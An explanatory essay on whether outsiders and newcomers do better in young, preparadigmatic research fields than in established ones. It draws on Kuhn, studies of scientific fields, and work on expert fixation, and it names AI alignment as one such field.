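# Whether outsiders have a greater advantage in young research fields than in established ones

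## What Kuhn claimed about newcomers, and about which fields

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who turned to the history and then the philosophy of science. In 1962, he argued that sciences go through long stretches of steady work, occasionally interrupted by revolutions. He added in passing that the people who invent the new framework in a revolution are almost always very young or very new to the field. If he was right, a field that needs new ideas has a reason to look for them among outsiders. But Kuhn had established sciences in mind, such as astronomy and physics, and some research fields have never reached the state he considered normal for a science.

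In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced his central idea to a year he spent among social scientists, from 1958 to 1959. They disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate, while physicists and astronomers normally did not. Kuhn doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions. He decided that their fields, unlike the social sciences, had a stock of achievements that everyone accepted as models for further work, and he called these achievements paradigms.

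### The basic terms

A *paradigm*, in the broad sense, is the body of shared achievements, methods and standards from which a research community learns which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. Newton's *Opticks* was the paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Physicists learned from it that light consists of material particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies. An *exemplar* is a single solved problem that newcomers study and imitate, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum, which every physics student works through. Kuhn at first used "paradigm" for both things and for several others. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of the word in his book.

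*Normal science* is research that solves puzzles inside an accepted paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn gives an example in the book's eighth chapter, *The Response to Crisis*. For sixty years after Newton first computed the motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth), the predicted motion was only half of what astronomers observed. Europe's best mathematical physicists kept working on the discrepancy, and hardly anyone took seriously the occasional proposal to change the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics.

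An *anomaly* is a result that violates what the paradigm has led researchers to expect. In the sixth chapter, *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn says that discovery begins when researchers recognize an anomaly. Most anomalies do little harm to the paradigm. Astronomers knew that Mercury did not move quite as Newtonian theory predicted, but they kept using the theory. A *crisis* is a period when the paradigm keeps failing on problems that its users think important, and its rules loosen. Physics went through a crisis just before Werner Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics of 1925, when Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

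In a *preparadigmatic field*, competing schools share no paradigm. Before Newton, one group of writers on optics took light to be particles coming off bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third held that the eye itself gives something off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, even a single school in such a field advances slowly, because its members spend so much effort arguing with other schools over fundamentals. "Young field" is a loose everyday equivalent, because optics went without a generally accepted view of light from remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century.

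### The passage on newcomers

Near the end of *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn claims that the people who arrive at a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". The claim follows his account of what scientists do once a paradigm starts to fail. They push the old rules as hard as they can to find out exactly where they break, try experiments almost at random, and propose speculative theories that they can easily abandon. Then a new paradigm, or a large enough hint of one, may come all at once to someone "deeply immersed in crisis". Kuhn does not try to explain this last step, which he thinks may never be understood, and youth or newness to the field is the only regularity he notes about the people who take it.

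This claim is only about who invents a replacement paradigm, which happens rarely. It doesn't address who does best at the puzzle-solving that takes up nearly all of most scientists' time. In chapter XII, Kuhn writes that the innovators' attention has "invariably" been concentrated on the problems that provoked the crisis, and that they are "usually" also young or new to the field. A newcomer from another department who doesn't understand what is going wrong in the field therefore doesn't fit his description.

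Kuhn argues that people "little committed by prior practice to the traditional rules of normal science" can more easily see that those rules "no longer define a playable game" and can more easily think of others. He attributes their advantage to this lack of commitment and does not appeal here to ideas or techniques brought from another discipline. A physicist who succeeds in biology because of a new instrument is therefore not an example of his mechanism, while a graduate student who has never studied any other field fits his description. A *newcomer* has recently begun work in a field, whatever their training, and an *outsider* trained mainly in another discipline. Kuhn's "young or new" covers both, and his explanation applies equally well to either.

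Kuhn thinks the *incumbents*, the researchers already established in the field, resist a new paradigm because they are confident that the old one will eventually solve its problems. He doesn't treat this as foolish, since without that confidence nobody would have the patience for normal science. He quotes Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked to "young and rising" ones, and Max Planck, who thought that new truths win because their opponents die. Those remarks are about who *accepts* a new theory. They fit the claim about who invents one, but they are not evidence for it, since a field could easily get its new ideas from older researchers and its converts from the young.

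In footnote 15 of *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn calls the generalization about youth so common as to be a cliché. He says that almost any list of fundamental contributions will give "impressionistic confirmation" of it, but that it "badly needs systematic investigation". The best data he knew of were in Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953). He found the book useful, but noted that Lehman had not singled out the contributions that reconceive a field or asked what special circumstances go with late productivity. The whole footnote concerns youth. Any argument for recruiting outsiders has to rest on the other half of Kuhn's claim, that the innovator may instead be "very new to the field", and for that he offers no data, not even an impressionistic list.

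Even if a perfect list showed that "almost all inventors of paradigms were new," we would still need to know how many people in the field were new to tell whether newcomers were more likely than established researchers to invent one. If nine in ten people in a field are new, we would expect about nine in ten of its inventors to be new even if newcomers had no advantage.

Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, reports that detailed studies of chemistry have largely undermined the picture of sudden rupture. Historians now see Lavoisier's chemical revolution as a long century of small changes, in which chemists kept using old practices alongside new ones. If a revolution has no single inventor, it makes little sense to ask how new to the field the inventor was. Kuhn partly conceded this in his first chapter, where he writes that one person seldom completes such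 a change and nobody completes it overnight. That fits poorly with the flash of insight he describes in chapter VIII. His claim about newcomers probably still holds for the first statement of a new theory, which often has an identifiable author, but it is much weaker for the whole reconstruction of a science.

### From crisis to the period before a paradigm

The newcomer passage doesn't discuss fields that have never had a paradigm. Kuhn comes closest six pages earlier in *The Response to Crisis*, on page 84, where he writes that all crises begin with the blurring of a paradigm and the loosening of the rules for research. In this respect, he says, research during a crisis very much resembles research before a paradigm, except that in a crisis "the locus of difference is both smaller and more clearly defined".

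The resemblance gives a reason to extend the claim about newcomers to fields that don't yet have a first paradigm. If newcomers do well in a crisis because the rules have loosened and nobody can still insist on the old way of doing things, they should do at least as well in these fields, where the rules are even looser.

The exception is a reason not to extend Kuhn's claim about newcomers to preparadigmatic fields. In a crisis, many able people have spent years on the same few failures, so a newcomer inherits a sharply stated problem and data that are, in Kuhn's phrase, "now all assembled". A newcomer to a preparadigmatic field inherits no such problem. The analogy with a crisis also fails in a second way. Kuhn's newcomers have an advantage over colleagues whose long practice ties them to the old rules. Where no such rules exist, nobody is tied to them, so newcomers gain no advantage from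 being free of them. This objection seems stronger than the argument it answers, because loose rules only give newcomers an opening, while their advantage over incumbents comes from the incumbents' commitment. However, it assumes that people in a preparadigmatic field are committed to nothing.

Kuhn describes fields without a paradigm most fully in his second chapter. He argues that every fact that might bear on a subject then seems equally relevant, so researchers begin by collecting, nearly at random, whatever facts are easy to find, including those already known from crafts like medicine and metallurgy. The "natural histories" that Francis Bacon and others compiled in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for any theory to explain. Rival schools then interpreted the facts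 differently. Each writer on optics before Newton had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose supporting experiments, and addressed the other schools as much as nature. These schools found much of what Newton later used, and Kuhn insists that their members were scientists even if the sum of their efforts was "something less than science".

Outsiders could easily enter a field that did not yet have a paradigm. Before a paradigm, researchers report their work in books for anyone interested in the subject, as Darwin still did in *On the Origin of Species*. Afterwards they write short articles for colleagues, the only people able to read them. Easier entry should increase the number of outsiders who contribute to a field without a paradigm, whether or not they are any better at it than insiders.

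Chapter II also contains a mechanism quite different from the one in the newcomer passage. Nobody can select or interpret facts without some body of belief, and a field with no theory of its own has to get that belief from elsewhere. Kuhn lists a current metaphysics, another science, and personal and historical accident as possible sources. Here a person from another discipline gains from what they bring, rather than from what they lack, as the newcomer to a field in crisis does. But the people already in the field also brought their beliefs from elsewhere, so an imported idea is an advantage only if it is better than theirs. The first paradigm usually comes from one of the existing schools, and doesn't seem to be the product of an open mind. The school's preconceptions led its members to concentrate on part of the evidence, as the fluid theory of electricity led Franklin's predecessors to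 concentrate on conduction.

Kuhn revised this distinction in the postscript he wrote in 1969, where he says that the members of *all* scientific communities, including the schools of the early period, share paradigms. When a field matures, it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that gives researchers a supply of hard puzzles, hints about how to solve them, and a guarantee that anyone clever enough will make progress. Kuhn had already written in the 1962 preface that each school worked under "something much like a paradigm", so this was only a partial reversal. A preparadigmatic field may therefore contain several paradigms, one for each school, as long as the schools have none in common.

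That revision partly answers the objection to extending the claim. If a school has a paradigm, its veterans can be as committed to it as any Newtonian was to Newton's, and a person who belongs to no school might see what they all miss. But a clever newcomer to a field of rival schools may solve a problem that only one school regards as a problem, whereas one who learns the exemplars of a mature field can count on solving something and having the whole community recognise the solution.

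The postscript also affects what "new to the field" means. Kuhn now writes that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter, and that such a group may have a hundred members or perhaps fewer than twenty-five. A chemist can therefore be an outsider to other chemists in the same department. Kuhn also no longer treats crisis as a strict requirement for a revolution, though it usually precedes one, and he adds that a new instrument or law from one specialty can set off a crisis in another.

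### Innovators with a training

Three years before *Structure*, Kuhn spoke at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. The usual view among the participants was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and think "divergently". Kuhn's paper, "The Essential Tension", disagreed. In the passages that Nye quotes, he argued that hardly any research, even by the greatest scientists, aims at revolution. Kuhn described normal research as a "highly convergent activity based firmly upon a settled consensus", which scientists acquire from textbooks and model problems. This conservative training leads to new ideas because people who have absorbed a tradition extend it until they reach anomalies they can no longer ignore. In his view, a successful scientist has to be both a "traditionalist" and an "iconoclast".

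The Utah paper makes it hard to read the newcomer passage as praise of ignorance, because somebody who does not know what the paradigm predicts cannot notice that a result has violated it. Kuhn's innovators need enough training to recognise the trouble and little enough practice to imagine other rules. This leaves them a fairly short period in which to innovate, though for some it lasts a long time. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn writes that considerable time passed between the first awareness of breakdown and the new theory in the cases of Copernicus and Einstein.

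A preparadigmatic field has no settled consensus to absorb, so nobody can serve the first half of this apprenticeship there. An outsider may have served it in another field, such as physics or mathematics. Kuhn never discusses whether discipline learned in one tradition carries over to a field that has none. If it does, outsiders from mature sciences bring discipline that the young field cannot teach; otherwise they are beginners like everyone else there.

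Outsiders have an *outsider advantage* if they make important contributions more often per person than insiders of similar ability. They could produce most of a field's important work without this advantage, simply because there are more of them. It remains open whether the advantage is larger or smaller in a field with no shared paradigm than in a mature one, or whether it becomes a disadvantage. "Important contributions" has to include more than Kuhn's replacement paradigms, since a field without a paradigm has none to replace.

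The answer matters in practice for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic because they disagree about the central problem, which methods apply to it and what would count as a solution, though some dispute the label.

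## Who counts as an outsider when a field has few insiders

Measuring an outsider advantage in a field like alignment requires first deciding who its outsiders are. This is fairly easy in chemistry, because chemists have degrees in the subject, have usually worked in it for years, know its literature and hold its posts, while most other people have none of these. In a young field, someone may have trained in another discipline, have arrived recently, not know the field's literature, or lack a position and funding, and any of these can be true without the others.

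### Four meanings of "outsider"

Gregor Mendel is hard to classify if outsiders are defined by their training. In their introduction, *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, Dietrich and Harman (2006) count as outsiders people who trained or worked in one intellectual community and then moved into another. Mendel was a clergyman with little or no formal training in anything called biology. He combined experimental physics from the University of Vienna with the practical plant and animal breeding of central Europe. He was an outsider to genetics, but so was everyone else, because the field did not yet exist. Dietrich and Harman accept that an outsider needs an "inside" to enter, and they group Mendel under "Outsiders before the Inside".

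How recently someone entered a field is a poor test of whether they are an outsider when the field is young. The biologist Ilya Metchnikoff studied how animals develop before he moved into immunology in the 1880s. He was new to immunology, but so was everyone else, because the field was only then forming. Once a field has existed for ten or twenty years, recency does separate people, but it classes the first students to take doctorates in the field as outsiders, even though they are the only people properly trained in it. Their supervisors, who founded the field, trained in other fields.

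People can also work at the centre of a field without knowing its literature. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two separate groups who did this for language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published such analyses since 2016. The other group began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability", and turned to language models in 2021 without engaging with the NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published on the NLP side, say that the newer group often reinvented old methods and that its popular tutorials cover the literature only from 2021 or 2022. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, records the same complaint but adds that the NLP researchers were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic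 work. The newer group knew neural networks well, so its members were hardly outsiders by training. They also had standing, since by 2024 money and prestige gave NLP researchers a reason to call their own work "mechanistic".

Position and funding also don't always depend on how long someone has worked in a field. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and made AI safety his main concern only around 2023. In September 2026 his non-profit, LawZero (2026), announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. According to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it will use the money for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Few long-serving alignment researchers have comparable resources. John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker who solved the problem of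 finding longitude at sea, was in the opposite position. *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) describes him as a self-taught craftsman who worked on the problem for fifty years. Despite that experience, he never had the credentials of the academic astronomers who favoured a rival method.

Studies count different kinds of outsider, and each kind has a different possible source of advantage. Recent arrivals may benefit from the lack of commitment to old rules that Kuhn described, while people who trained elsewhere may benefit from a technique they bring with them. Cattani and colleagues discuss "focused naïveté", a useful ignorance of a field's assumptions, which a person can lose by reading. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, distinguish technical marginality, the distance between a person's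 expertise and the problem's field, from social marginality, the distance from a profession's establishment. They used being a woman in science as their measure of social marginality. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) links teams with many beginners to more disruptive papers, but it defines a beginner as somebody with no earlier publication, which includes a biology student writing a first paper and excludes a published physicist who moves into biology.

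### Shares and rates

Nobody has trained in a field that has just begun, so outsiders make all of its breakthroughs and all of its mistakes, and write all of its forgotten papers. The claim that outsiders made the breakthroughs in a new field is therefore usually true, but we learn almost nothing from it. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite studies of molecular biology and protein crystallography which found that the scientists responsible for major innovations tended to be marginal to the field. This is unsurprising, because both fields were young at the time. Sociologists were already arguing in the 1980s about how to measure marginality, with X-ray astronomy as the test case.

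The right measure is the rate of breakthroughs per outsider divided by the rate per insider. If N stands for the number of people and B for the number of breakthroughs, the relative rate is

R = (B_outsiders / N_outsiders) ÷ (B_insiders / N_insiders).

When the two groups are of similar ability, an R above 1 is an outsider advantage. Rearranging the formula shows why shares mislead:

B_outsiders / B_insiders = R × (N_outsiders / N_insiders).

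The last ratio is small in a mature field and large in a young one, as in this invented example.

| | Mature field | Young field |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 900 | 20 |
| Breakthroughs by insiders | 18 | 1 |
| Insiders' rate | 2% | 5% |
| Outsiders or newcomers | 100 | 180 |
| Breakthroughs by outsiders or newcomers | 4 | 4 |
| Their rate | 4% | 2.2% |
| Their share of all breakthroughs | 18% | 80% |
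| Relative rate, R | 2 | 0.44 |

Person for person, outsiders in the mature field do twice as well as insiders, while newcomers in the young field do less than half as well as insiders. Someone looking only at a list of breakthroughs would conclude instead that newcomers thrive in the young field and hardly matter in the mature one. If R had been 2 in the young field, newcomers would have made 18 of its 19 breakthroughs, or 95%. Newcomers can therefore make 80% of a field's breakthroughs and still be at a serious disadvantage.

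The figure of 0.44 is also fragile, because it depends on a single breakthrough by an insider. If insiders had made two, R would be 0.22, and if they had made none, R would be undefined. Real young fields have numbers about this small, so one field's history is weak evidence, and a serious test has to pool many fields.

A researcher can't use R to decide which field to enter, either. Suppose the young field had easier problems, so that 2 of its 20 insiders and 9 of its 180 newcomers made breakthroughs. The newcomers' rate would be 5%, higher than outsiders' 4% in the mature field but only half the rate of the young field's insiders. An ambitious outsider might sensibly choose the young field because outsiders succeed more often there, despite having no advantage over its insiders.

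Even when breakthroughs are counted correctly, it is hard to know who could have made one. Jeppesen and Lakhani had unusually good records from InnoCentive, a company that offers cash prizes for solving other firms' research problems. During their study, 14,659 people opened at least one problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. That is 0.4% of those who looked, or 5.9% of those who submitted. If outsiders who doubt their own ideas drop out before submitting more often than insiders do, counting only submissions makes outsiders look better than they are, so Jeppesen and Lakhani modelled the decision to submit separately from the chance of winning. Historians of a young field usually know who succeeded but have no list of the people who looked at the problem without proposing a solution.

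*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a group with a large share of output but a low rate per person, though it measures papers rather than breakthroughs. It covers computer-science papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, and splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In 2025 the archive had 203,928 active authors who had first posted a computer-science paper after 2021, and 68,081 who had been active in both 2021 and 2025. The new authors averaged 0.33 of a paper that year and the continuing ones 0.99. Each group therefore produced about 67,000 papers' worth of work, but the new group had three times as many people.

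Much of this gap is probably between people who persist and people who don't, so it doesn't show that new authors are worse at research. The continuing authors, who by definition stayed, averaged 0.70 of a paper in 2021. Those who were inactive by 2025 averaged 0.34, almost exactly what the new authors averaged later. About three quarters of the authors who entered between 2010 and 2024 had also published elsewhere before, so they were new to the archive but not to research.

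A study can also make newcomers look too successful. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) calls the identification of new entrants "itself a measurement choice" and includes only people with at least three first-author papers on language processing. That threshold suits the paper's purpose of finding out where committed newcomers publish, but it would inflate a success rate because it excludes people who tried the field and left before writing three such papers.

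### Who works in new fields

New fields draw most of their people from other disciplines, but often from only a few. Coccia (2018), in *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields*, searched a large publication database for papers on the human microbiome (the microbes that live in the body), evolutionary robotics and astrobiology. In each field, three to five disciplines produced over 80% of the papers. The earliest microbiome papers he found, from 2002, came from a microbiologist and a researcher in a department of medicine, and those two disciplines were still among the main contributors in 2017. Someone from medicine who joined microbiome research was therefore hardly an outsider, since much of the field had the same training.

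Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, have much broader data. They collected 1.45 million arXiv papers from the years up to 2018 and treated each of the archive's 175 subject tags as a field. As the archive was doubling in size every six years, they measured a field by its share of each year's papers. They kept the 72 fields that had at least ten years of activity and a single peak, with the peak at least three years from either end of the data. To these they fitted a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly:

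G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−(t−α)/β) · e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β)).

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak and β sets the width of the curve. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields well. Replacing t with (t−α)/β puts fast and slow fields on one timeline, which the researchers divided into five stages. Creation covers the first 2.5% of the area under the curve, adoption runs to 16%, the peak stage to 50% and early decay to 84%. The rest is late decay.

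Authors in the creation stage published in an average of 16.9 fields over their careers, compared with 7.9 for authors in late decay. They worked in smaller teams (2 authors per paper versus 4.5), and their papers carried slightly more field tags (2.36 versus 2.05). Citations per paper peaked in the adoption stage, after the field's very beginning but before it was at its largest. Singh and colleagues suggest that these papers were the founding works that drew others in.

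These figures describe the composition of early fields. They don't show whether outsiders had an advantage, because the study does not compare how often creation-stage authors from other fields wrote an important paper with how often the other creation-stage authors did. If wide-ranging authors wrote nine tenths of both the important early papers and the worthless ones, the averages would look the same, even though these authors had no advantage.

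The study's count of fields is weak evidence that early authors had trained elsewhere. It covers only authors with an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers that became available in 2012. Someone who wrote a paper in 1995 would normally have one only if they were still active almost two decades later, so the early authors in the sample are mostly people with long careers. They posted 55 papers on average, against 27 for authors in late decay. Both groups covered roughly one field for every three papers, so the early authors may have covered more fields simply because they wrote more. The count also spans whole careers, so many of the early authors' 16.9 fields may have come after the new one.

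The arXiv tags are an awkward stand-in for fields. Only the archive's administrators can create a tag, and they first consider the size of the research community, so a new field may be well established before it gets one. Most tags date from the archive's first years. Combinatorics, one of the largest fields in the sample, is centuries older than arXiv, so its "creation" stage is the period when mathematicians began to post papers there.

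The archive's short history also distorts the figures on career stage, so they support Kuhn's remark about youth less strongly than they seem to. Singh and colleagues found that authors in the creation stage were 8% of the way through their careers, against 60% in late decay. But they measured careers only by arXiv papers, counting an author's first paper there as 0% and the last as 100%. A physicist who had published in journals for thirty years and first posted to arXiv in 1992 would count as a beginner. Since arXiv opened in 1991, nearly everyone who posted in its early years was at the start of a record there, whatever their age.

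In the journal version, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) add that papers from the creation stage are the most disruptive. Their index is high when later papers cite a work without also citing its references. However, the index uses only citations between arXiv papers, and early papers often had little on arXiv to cite. A paper that cites nothing on arXiv gets the highest possible score once another arXiv paper cites it, even if it is conventional. Singh and colleagues warn against reading any of their results as causal.

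### A fair comparison

Answering the question would require sending similar people into fields that differ only in maturity. For example, two hundred physicists of the same age and with equally good records could be split evenly between an established branch of biology and a new one. Researchers would follow all of them for the same number of years, including those who leave, and compare each half with the insiders in its field. This would give an R for each field. Dividing the young field's R by the mature field's R would show whether newness helps or hurts outsiders. In the invented example, the result is 0.44 divided by 2, or 0.22, so outsiders lose most of their standing relative to insiders by choosing the young field.

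Nobody can assign physicists to fields in this way. Physicists choose their fields, and those who choose a young one are probably more adventurous than their colleagues or have had fewer offers elsewhere. The nearest substitute is an event that pushes researchers into a field for reasons unrelated to their talent, such as the closure of a laboratory or a new source of grants. The comparison would also need the same standard for an important contribution in both fields, but rival schools in a young field disagree about what counts as important. One could wait twenty years and see which early work lasted, but by then the school that won will have written the textbooks, which could bias the judgment in its favor.

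## Whether researchers can be entrenched before a paradigm exists

Nobody can run that experiment on physicists, but one can still ask whether the cause Kuhn proposed could operate in a young field. Spelled out, his argument in *The Response to Crisis* has four steps:

1. Long practice commits incumbents to the rules of their field.
2. This commitment hides alternatives from them.
3. Newcomers lack the commitment.
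4. Newcomers therefore see the alternatives sooner.

A preparadigmatic field has no common rules, so the argument applies there only if something else commits researchers to their approach. *Entrenchment* is resistance to new approaches that comes from habit, reputation, or control of money and positions, and none of these obviously requires a paradigm.

### Habits of thought

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how quickly a habit can keep people from seeing a better method. He asked people how they would measure a given amount of water using three empty jugs. In an example from Bilalić and McLeod's *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 units, then pour off 3 units twice.

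*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) summarizes Luchins's results. Luchins gave participants five problems that all had the same kind of solution, then two that also had a shortcut. With jugs of 15, 39 and 3 units, for example, the long method gives 18, but so does adding 15 and 3. Over 80% of the participants missed the shortcut. He then set a problem that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had not been given the five practice problems.

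Luchins's subjects belonged to no research community and had no reputation to protect, but a few minutes of success were enough to establish the habit. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson likewise describe people becoming entrenched in strategies they develop themselves, and they found that this effect was linked to how specific the strategy was.

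The habit does seem to depend on some earlier success. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 water-jug puzzles for practice and found that flexibility fell linearly as the number rose. A young field has few solved problems to practise on, so its members should form weaker habits, unless they count results that only their own school accepts as successes. However, an experiment with at most 40 practice puzzles per person is weak evidence for predictions about a research career.

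Expertise takes more than a few minutes to develop, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move pattern that all young players learn, and the other was a less familiar three-move solution. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the three-move solution, but many of the others didn't. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter solution found it. Weaker players saw only this second version, and their results provide a comparison for measuring how much the familiar solution hurt the experts' performance.

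| Experts, with both solutions available | Found the short one | Weaker players, with only the short one available | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C (average) | 0% |

Each row compares players about three standard deviations apart in skill, so the weaker player would almost never beat the stronger one. Experts do not expect the effect to be this strong. Twelve experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the short one.

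The weaker players' results matter just as much for Kuhn's argument. The familiar solution reduced the experts to the level of ordinary players, but not clearly below it. Average players had nothing to distract them, but they still never found the short mate because they weren't good enough. In Luchins's task, by contrast, people without the habit did far better than people with it, because the shortcut needed no skill. Fixation among incumbents therefore helps newcomers only when newcomers are able to find the alternative that incumbents miss.

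Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility, since the best players stayed flexible. That expertise may be hard to gain in a young field. Chess has fixed rules and many known patterns to master, and in a field with nothing comparable, the most experienced people may be more like candidate masters than grandmasters.

In a later paper, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), the same three researchers tracked players' eyes. Candidate masters who said they were looking for a shorter solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The effect persisted in the altered position, where players who had already seen the two-solution version took 78 seconds to find the short mate and similar players who had not seen it took 37. When Luchins warned his subjects "Don't be blind", more than half found the shortcut, according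 to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The chess players already knew that they should look for something better, but this didn't help them. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that scientists overlook evidence against a favourite theory in the same way, but they have shown this mechanism only in chess.

Although chess players share knowledge of the smothered mate, as physicists share exemplars, the fixation occurred in each player individually, and a trick that a player had worked out alone would presumably have had the same effect. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane (2010) defines *cognitive entrenchment* as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the organised knowledge they use to make sense of a subject. A lone inventor could meet this definition. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where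 people direct their attention, as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid it. If so, researchers whose problems keep changing should be less entrenched than equally experienced colleagues in a settled field. However, a young field can be in turmoil while an individual researcher keeps using one untested method for decades.

Personal fixation, then, can arise without a paradigm, but a paradigm gives everyone the same fixation. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn writes that students who work through a field's exemplars acquire a "group-licensed way of seeing", so that they view a new situation as their colleagues do. Incumbents who share a fixation leave much more for newcomers to discover than equally stubborn incumbents whose habits are unrelated. Suppose that ten researchers each have an 80% chance of missing some alternative. If they all learned the same method and miss the same things, the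 chance that all ten miss it is 80%. If their habits are unrelated, the chance is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

### Schools and founders

Many researchers in a young field learn their habits from the leader of a school. Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes several schools in the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin's work gave the field a paradigm. One group took attraction to be a basic electrical phenomenon and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Its members put off studying conduction, a recent discovery, for as long as they could. Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, was still defending an older view when nearly everyone else had abandoned it. Franklin wrote that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil. Franklin was not a neutral witness, but the case suggests that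 a researcher can form a lasting commitment in a field that has no paradigm.

Kuhn's electricians also show why a lack of commitment is not enough. The school that treated electricity as a fluid had its own blind spots, since its theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly. But the theory led several members to try to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn thinks that someone exploring nature at random might never have discovered it. A newcomer with no attachment to the fluid theory would have avoided its blind spots but had no reason to try bottling electricity.

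### Judges who favour their own side

Habit and training affect what researchers notice, and promotion affects who stays in the field. Akerlof and Michaillat's *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018) models a science with two paradigms, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Students adopt their tenured supervisor's paradigm for life. One randomly chosen tenured scientist later evaluates each student for tenure.

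Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm. The probability that unbiased judges would reject a candidate is α if the candidate holds the better paradigm and 1 − β, which is higher, if the candidate holds the worse one. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the *power* of the science, by analogy with a statistical test. Power is low when judges can't tell good work from bad, or don't try.

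The judges also have a bias, ε, towards their own side. For a candidate with the better paradigm, the chance of rejection is (1 − ε)α before a like-minded judge and (1 + ε)α before an opponent. For a candidate with the worse paradigm, the chance of success is (1 + ε)β before a like-minded judge and (1 − ε)β before an opponent. Averaging over the judges gives the difference between the two groups' success rates:

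J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ.

The share of scientists with the better paradigm then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ),

where λ is the rate at which tenured scientists train students. The better paradigm gains ground when J is positive and loses it when J is negative. If power is low enough, J changes sign at a threshold:

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

As an invented example, suppose unbiased judges would promote 60% of candidates with the better paradigm and 50% of the others, so α is 0.4 and β is 0.5, and let ε be 0.2. The threshold is then about 22%. If 10% of tenured scientists hold the better paradigm, its candidates succeed 53.6% of the time and their rivals 58%, so the better paradigm gradually dies out. If 30% hold it, the rates are 56.8% and 54%, and it eventually takes over. It would win from either starting point if there were no bias, or if the bias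 remained but better tests cut the rivals' unbiased success rate from 50% to 40%.

Where tests are weak, as they often are in young fields, the outcome can therefore depend on who happened to be there first. In the example, one founder out of five is a starting share of 20%, just below the threshold, and two are 40%, well above it, so a single person's opinion could decide which paradigm wins. But the equations treat scientists as a continuous quantity, and in a group of five, one retirement or quarrel could matter more than anything in the model. Akerlof and Michaillat also take the starting shares as given, so they don't model how the first adopters choose a side, which is much of what happens in a young field.

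A field that trains students quickly will also settle sooner on whichever paradigm it is heading towards, right or wrong, because the retirement rate cancels out of the equation but the training rate, λ, does not.

Rival schools probably make the tests weaker. Kuhn observes in his ninth chapter that schools which disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution "talk through each other", because each paradigm roughly meets the standards it sets for itself. A judge may then reject a rival's student in good faith. According to *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), a bad tradition can spread even when researchers try to do their best. If its methods make positive results more likely, its followers can crowd out others competing for jobs and limited journal space.

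Established fields can have weak tests too. Medicine was already ancient in the 1830s, when the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness with those bled later. The early group's death rate was 76% higher. In 1942, a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients. Akerlof and Michaillat explain that evidence existed, but physicians rose in the profession by showing that they could carry out the accepted treatments. All four of their historical cases come from established professions (astronomy, medicine and economics), so only their model supports applying the argument to young fields.

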